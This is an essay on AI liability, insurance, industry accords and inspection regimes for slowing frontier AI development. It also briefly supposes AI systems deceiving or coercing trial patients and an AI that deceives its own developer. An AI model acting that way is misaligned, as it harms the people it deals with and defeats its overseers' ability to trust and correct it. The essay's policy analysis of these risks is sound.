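Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the money earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that points to a much larger danger. The company would compensate the victim and pay punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.

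Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some people into joining, and several become ill. The company was lucky that the system's faults came to light in a trial and not in a catastrophe, and it couldn't have known this would happen when it released the system. Weil would therefore make the company pay for the danger it created as well as for the injuries.

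*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the punitive damages, S, that one victim would receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

- N is the expected harm that the company could never pay for.
- CP is the victim's own loss.
- CT is the total harm the company can be expected to cause and pay for.
- EP measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is connected to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
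- EA is the average of this measure across all the harms the company can pay for.

The company in the invented example has $5 billion, so $15 billion of a $20 billion accident would go unpaid. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the expected unpaid loss, N, is $75 million a year. The company's AI also causes $10 million of smaller injuries a year, including $2 million to one victim. If that victim's injury has an average connection to the catastrophe, the victim receives a fifth of N, or $15 million, in punitive damages. An injury with twice the average connection would bring $30 million, and an unconnected one would bring no punitive damages.

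Monitoring would lower N from $75 million to $30 million, which saves the company $45 million a year in expected punitive damages. Adding the $15 million in savings that the company already counted brings the total to $60 million, so the company buys the monitoring. Weil's rule gives a company with $5 billion the same incentive as one that could pay for everything. However, the company still refuses if monitoring would also lose it customers to a rival.

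### Whether courts could apply it

N is the hardest number for a jury to estimate. Weil suggests that testers first estimate whether a model is capable of causing a particular catastrophe, then how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harm from every scenario they examine gives a minimum for N. Jurors would have to judge the danger by what the company knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model, and then choose a figure within the range that a reasonable person could have reached.

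That range could be enormous. Weil imagines a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At an assumed $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people count as $80 quadrillion, so N is $80 billion. An expert who thought the chance was one in ten million would put N at $8 billion. Either sum would bankrupt a company with $5 billion, so the company would gain little by reducing the chance from one in a million to one in ten million. The proposal works much better for catastrophes whose damages moderately exceed what the company can pay than for extinction.

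A company might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, it could train its AI never to deceive patients but leave it willing to deceive its developer. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and says the formula should therefore weight EP heavily. This helps only if someone can measure EP and at least some victims remain to sue.

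Some catastrophes may come without any near miss, and in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles these badly. Weil also thinks courts could not reasonably make a lab pay for accidents that happen because its progress frightened rival labs into cutting corners.

Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also expects the awards to vary so much that companies may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work.

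Trout would replace them with a government fee on each large training run. Officials would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts would estimate the chances in a regular survey. Experts would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method meant to reward honesty. The government could ignore a company's own estimates when setting its fee, to stop developers from lying to reduce what they pay. The fees would help fund safety research.

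A fee doesn't depend on a near miss or a lawsuit, an advantage over Weil's plan. But someone still has to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and the average of many guesses isn't necessarily accurate.

### What an insurer could reward

An insurer also charges for the risk of an accident before one happens. In the invented example, an insurer covering the company for $20 billion would need a yearly premium of $100 million to break even without monitoring, or $40 million with it. The $60 million discount would more than pay for the monitoring. But a company with $5 billion wouldn't choose to buy this policy, because it expects to lose only $25 million a year without insurance. Most of the premium would protect other people.

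Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer charges the same premium because it can't tell whether the company monitors its models, monitoring saves the company nothing.

Insurers can also limit the problem by making the company pay part of each loss, refusing cover until it adopts a precaution, or inspecting it. Cyber insurers, for instance, often require customers to use more than a password to log in. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect power plants, and the results affect each plant's premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI insurers could similarly base premiums on red-teaming and performance tests.

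Insurers would need such tests because past claims are a poor guide to AI risk. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. By the time an insurer has collected a few years of claims, its customers are using very different systems.

Many claims may also arrive at once. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could affect thousands of businesses. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of a claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about five a year. If they all come from the same flaw, it will usually have none, but about once in 200 years it will have 1,000. Both cases average five claims a year, but 1,000 claims in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

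### The market in 2026

Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Such a policy may cover an AI accident by default, but the insurer hasn't charged for that risk, so a customer that uses AI carefully gets no discount.

Some insurers are excluding AI-related claims from their policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes standard wording from Verisk that removes some generative AI claims from general liability policies. The wording has been available to American insurers since January. W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that more insurers seemed to be preparing exclusions.

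An insurance exclusion makes the company bear the loss itself, which may encourage caution if the company can afford to pay. If it can't, the exclusion leaves victims with less compensation and removes an insurer that might have inspected the company.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI:

| Insurer | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Backing for guarantees of a model's performance, since 2018 |
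| Armilla | Up to $25 million of AI liability cover |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Up to $50 million for failures of AI agents, tied to an audit |

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position on a threat, they claimed to cover it in 53% of cases and excluded it in 20%, and the rest were unclear. These figures come largely from public descriptions, so they probably overstate what insurers would pay. Several products cover losses from facts invented by AI, but none covers the combined losses if a major model fails for many customers at once.

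The specialist policies would also cover very little of a catastrophe. A $50 million policy would cover 0.25% of the $20 billion accident, and a fair discount for monitoring would be only $150,000 a year.

Insurers have little recent experience to draw on in setting higher limits. Trout and colleagues describe wrongful-death suits over AI in 2025, but one can't tell from a suit what a company expects to pay. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date".

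### Compulsory cover

A government could require developers to insure against catastrophes. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks the requirement's usefulness would depend on its details. If it covered many companies and many small harms, with limits of around $100 million, insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. Trout instead favours requiring only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Under this proposal, developers couldn't use an insurer they owned, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent.

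In the invented example, a $2 billion policy wouldn't by itself change the company's decision. The company and its insurer would together have $7 billion at stake, so if premiums matched expected losses, monitoring would be worth $21 million a year to the company. Monitoring would pay for itself only if the policy were at least $8.3 billion.

The insurer could still get the company to monitor by making it a condition of coverage. If the same insurer covered every developer on that condition, none would lose customers to a rival that didn't monitor. Trout expects a single specialist insurer to do more to prevent accidents for a different reason: it wouldn't have to worry that a competitor would benefit from its safety research.

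Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this cover voluntarily. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at annual premiums of about 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. They might not sell any policies much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and force insurers to provide joint cover if the developers failed to agree.

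A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have access to their experts, and each member would have a reason to watch the others. But members could agree not to scrutinize one another closely. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer might prefer weak industry standards, since its customers would then lose fewer lawsuits. Trout sees this as a reason to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability.

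### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power has a system of this kind. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners responsible for harm to the public, requires them to insure against it, and limits what they can owe. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describe how the owners share the cost of an accident:

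| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The damaged site's insurer |
| Next $15 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Next $0.8 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress decides whether to provide more |

Every nuclear plant owner helps pay for a serious accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After one utility ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

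After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance coverage, so nobody knows how well the rest would work.

Critics argue that the liability cap subsidises risk. Suppose a company could pay for all $20 billion of damage from an accident, but the law limits its liability to $10 billion. The cap saves the company an expected $50 million a year if it doesn't monitor, but only $20 million if it does. This reduces the value of monitoring to the company from $60 million a year to $30 million. If monitoring costs $40 million a year, the company would pay for it without the cap but not with it.

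Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay, so a cap well above their assets, combined with compulsory insurance up to the cap, can make them pay more. This is right for the company with $5 billion. If it had to insure up to a $15 billion cap, monitoring would save it $45 million a year in premiums, so it would buy the monitoring. A cap therefore weakens incentives most for the richest developers, which could have paid the damages without one.

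For nuclear power, estimates of the subsidy differ by a factor of more than 50. Writing in Regulation (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes describes a study that put it as high as $33 million per reactor per year. A correction he co-wrote cut that estimate to about a tenth. Heyes considers both figures unreliable because they assume that insurers know the true risk. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. In explaining its estimate, the office mentions a $500 billion accident occurring three times in every 100 million years, which would average only $15,000 a year.

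Heyes also points out that a liability cap leaves regulators to do more to prevent accidents. Reactor owners face federal safety rules as well as insurers' inspections, so the industry's safety record can't show that insurance alone would be enough for AI.

The comparison with AI has other limits. A nuclear accident happens at a known site and releases radiation that inspectors can measure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a 2026 paper on cross-border AI liability, predicts disputes over what would count as an "AI incident" for insurance. The nuclear industry also spreads its risk over 95 reactors, while there are only about five frontier labs. To raise the same $15 billion, each lab would have to promise about $3 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but the company in the invented example would have to pledge more than half of what it owns.

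## Agreements that bind all rivals

A company that refuses to take a precaution alone may still want a rule that makes every company take it. In the invented example, a company that had to pay for the whole $20 billion accident would still not monitor alone, because losing customers to its rival would leave it $10 million a year worse off. If the rival monitored too, neither would lose customers, and the company would spend $40 million to save an expected $60 million.

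A company that would lose between $13.3 billion and $23.3 billion in an accident, counting lost business as well as compensation, would support a rule requiring all rivals to monitor but would not monitor without one. A company with less at stake would oppose the rule, because monitoring costs it more than it saves even when rivals do the same. A company with more at stake would monitor even without the rule.

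An agreement also needs some way to catch cheats. If the company secretly stopped monitoring while its rival continued, it would save $40 million and take $30 million of profit from the rival. Its expected losses would rise by $60 million, so it would still gain $10 million a year by cheating.

### When one lab slows down alone

The same problem is much larger in Gan's model, where three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the other two only cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as a common rule would achieve.

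Most of that improvement comes from the lab that slowed down. It had been creating a third of the danger, and removing nearly all of that third would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61% even if its rivals changed nothing. The rivals also slow down a little, because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, so another month's lead adds proportionately less to its expected earnings. But if the prize is worth less than three times what a lab is worth without it, the rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

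The table uses Gan's formulas to show why a lab wouldn't volunteer. It assumes that each lab is worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and that the winner gets another $300 billion. The values in the table account for the chance of catastrophe and for the wait.

| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe | Value of the first lab | Value of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 75% | $48 billion | $48 billion |
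| Only the first lab slows down | 57% | $38 billion | $102 billion |
| All slow down | 6% | $158 billion | $158 billion |
| Rivals slow down, but the first lab spends 7.7% of its computing power on capability | 22% | $268 billion | $75 billion |

A lab that slows down alone makes everyone safer but cuts its own chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%. It ends up poorer, while its rivals more than double in value. A rule that applied to all three labs would more than triple their value, but each could gain another $110 billion by breaking it. Gan therefore expects that a voluntary promise to slow down would collapse.

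### The calls for a slower pace

In early September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Within days, leaders of the biggest American AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events on Saturday, September 12:

- At 10 a.m. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress.
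- An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right."
- At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.
- At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic had tried to get companies to compete on safety. Amodei had since concluded that spending more on safety was not enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so safety work could keep up.

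The leaders attached different conditions. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops whatever its rivals did, but limits on speed would depend on others. He wanted the leading labs to agree on those limits with help from the American government and other democracies, and governments to then seek agreements with authoritarian countries.

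Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He used "pacing" in a fairly mild sense, to mean that progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could be. The same day, he said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

President Trump resisted the idea. His administration had long favoured light regulation and didn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the same objection and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favoured them.

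This isn't a fair test, because by Gan's figures a lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would still lose by slowing down first. But the suspicion is reasonable, because an equal slowdown would preserve the existing ranking, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long. Gan describes its four layers of control and audit:

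1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding".

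Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

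The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
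| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company could meet the second deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because nothing specifies when the auditor must finish or what happens if the findings are bad. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but it is a good question, because each company will choose its own auditor and may prefer a lenient one.

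Penalties matter too. Amodei compared outside evaluators to bank regulators. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic could report a problem, but the accord would not require anyone to fix it.

### Whether audits can slow a race

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from finishing early. It could reduce the danger somewhat by getting labs to do more safety work, but even five times as much safety spending would leave the chance of catastrophe above 50%, partly because the labs would race faster. Even if the four layers became law, each lab would still be free to choose its speed.

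The best reply is that the accord may train the inspectors a speed limit needs. Labs can't safely agree to slow down until each can tell whether the others are doing so, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Auditors who already knew a lab's staff, computing records and unreleased models could start enforcing a limit much sooner than a new agency could.

Amodei's later proposals would fit this sequence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November. The first three are risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the labs. The last two are a limit on how fast AI can improve itself and a slower pace for frontier development as a whole.

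The accord's audits aren't designed to check whether a lab has kept to an agreed limit on the share of its chips used for capability research. They examine whether models are safe, and an auditor could do that thoroughly without learning how the lab divides its chips. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the results, so rivals might learn nothing from them. The case for relying on these audits would be much stronger if the auditors' contracts covered computing records and let them tell the other signatories whether a lab had kept to the limit.

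### Why rivals may not simply agree

Competition law makes such an agreement risky. Companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more, so American courts normally treat an agreement between rivals to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it did any good.

An agreement between rivals to slow their releases can harm customers. Suppose two AI companies each spend $20 million a year on releasing models sooner, only to stop the other from taking their customers. If they agreed to release less often, each would save $20 million, and their customers would wait longer for better models. The companies would want this agreement even if it prevented no accidents, so a court can't assume a slowdown is for safety just because the companies say it is.

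Antitrust law is more lenient toward agreements on technical standards. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting work, so a court weighs their effects on competition before condemning them. Even then, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful.

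Gan thinks the law should distinguish safety standards and limits on research from agreements on prices or output. In Gan's model, a common rule frees computing power that labs can use to serve customers, but it also delays better AI models. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. A company may normally choose to slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow, so much of the case depends on whether the leaders agreed to slow down or only shared an opinion. They made their statements within nine hours of each other,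 but each was responding to a public essay.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs from one country would write the rules for everyone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A waiver could cover more than safety, because labs that met to discuss when to release their next models would also learn when they could afford to raise prices.

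In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could state, for example, that labs may share test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour but not prices or release dates. Competition law would still protect customers. But the guidance would tell companies only how the government intends to enforce the law, and private customers could still sue.

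The accord doesn't fit neatly into either of these options. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the task force. This makes a federal antitrust case over the companies' safety meetings less likely, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

Legislation would avoid most of the problem. If Congress set the speed limit, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other, and American law generally lets rivals lobby for a rule together. The limit would also bind companies that hadn't volunteered.

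### Rivals abroad

An American law would not stop a Chinese developer from catching up. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slowed further, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

Gan's model suggests that an agreement would reduce risk much less if a limited lead kept the delay short. A common rule that could delay the labs by only 12 months would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe instead of 6%, and a six-month limit would leave a little over 60%. These figures exclude any danger that foreign labs create themselves. The lead may shrink if foreign developers copy American discoveries, or grow if governments protect those discoveries better.

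So even a short lead is worth using, but most of the possible benefit depends on an agreement with China. Huamani and Chan describe four levels of agreement that Amodei proposed, from easiest to hardest:

1. Ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models for dangers such as hacking before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Limit the speed at which AI systems can improve themselves.
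4. Slow AI development as a whole, or pause it.

Amodei compares the third level to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. Those governments distrusted each other too, which makes the comparison encouraging, but missiles are much easier to count than experiments inside a data centre. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, considers the necessary cooperation between countries "highly unrealistic" at present.

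The objection about China is weaker for measures that barely slow anyone down. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would reduce American developers' lead only slightly. Competition with China is also not a reason for American labs to hide safety failures from one another.

### What inspectors would have to show

To enforce a limit on capability research, inspectors would need to establish several facts:

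- how many chips a company controls, including rented ones and any abroad;
- how much of their time goes to capability research, safety research and customers;
- whether the company has stronger models that it hasn't disclosed;
- whether better methods let it make the same progress with fewer chips.

The second is especially hard because the categories overlap. If an experiment makes a coding agent more reliable, a lab could call it safety research, as it might to claim a tax credit. AI systems that do research also make it harder to separate serving users from improving the next model, since a lab's own researchers are among the users.

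A very strict limit would need extremely precise inspections, because inspectors could account for 99% of a lab's chips and still miss cheating that gives it a large advantage. Under the common rule in Gan's model, each lab uses 0.06% of its computing power on capability. By Gan's formulas, a lab that secretly used 1% would finish about 23 months before its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to about 74%.

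A milder limit is easier to police. Under the rule that delays the labs by 12 months, each spends 7.7% on capability. A lab that secretly spent another percentage point would gain less than a month. The milder rule leaves a much higher chance of catastrophe, but a strict rule might be no safer if labs can break it without being caught.

Limits on electricity would be even easier to check, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Wachter suggests restricting AI companies' access to electricity, water and other resources as one way to slow them down. The limits would also leave less computing power for safety research and customers, and a lab could respond by shifting more of what remained to capability research.

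Inspectors would also have to keep what they saw confidential. A lab won't readily open its computing records to people who might tell a competitor which experiments worked, and governments would worry even more about foreign inspectors. Inspectors could report only whether a lab kept to the limit. The other labs would then have to trust that judgement, so they would need a say in choosing the inspectors and a way to demand a second inspection.
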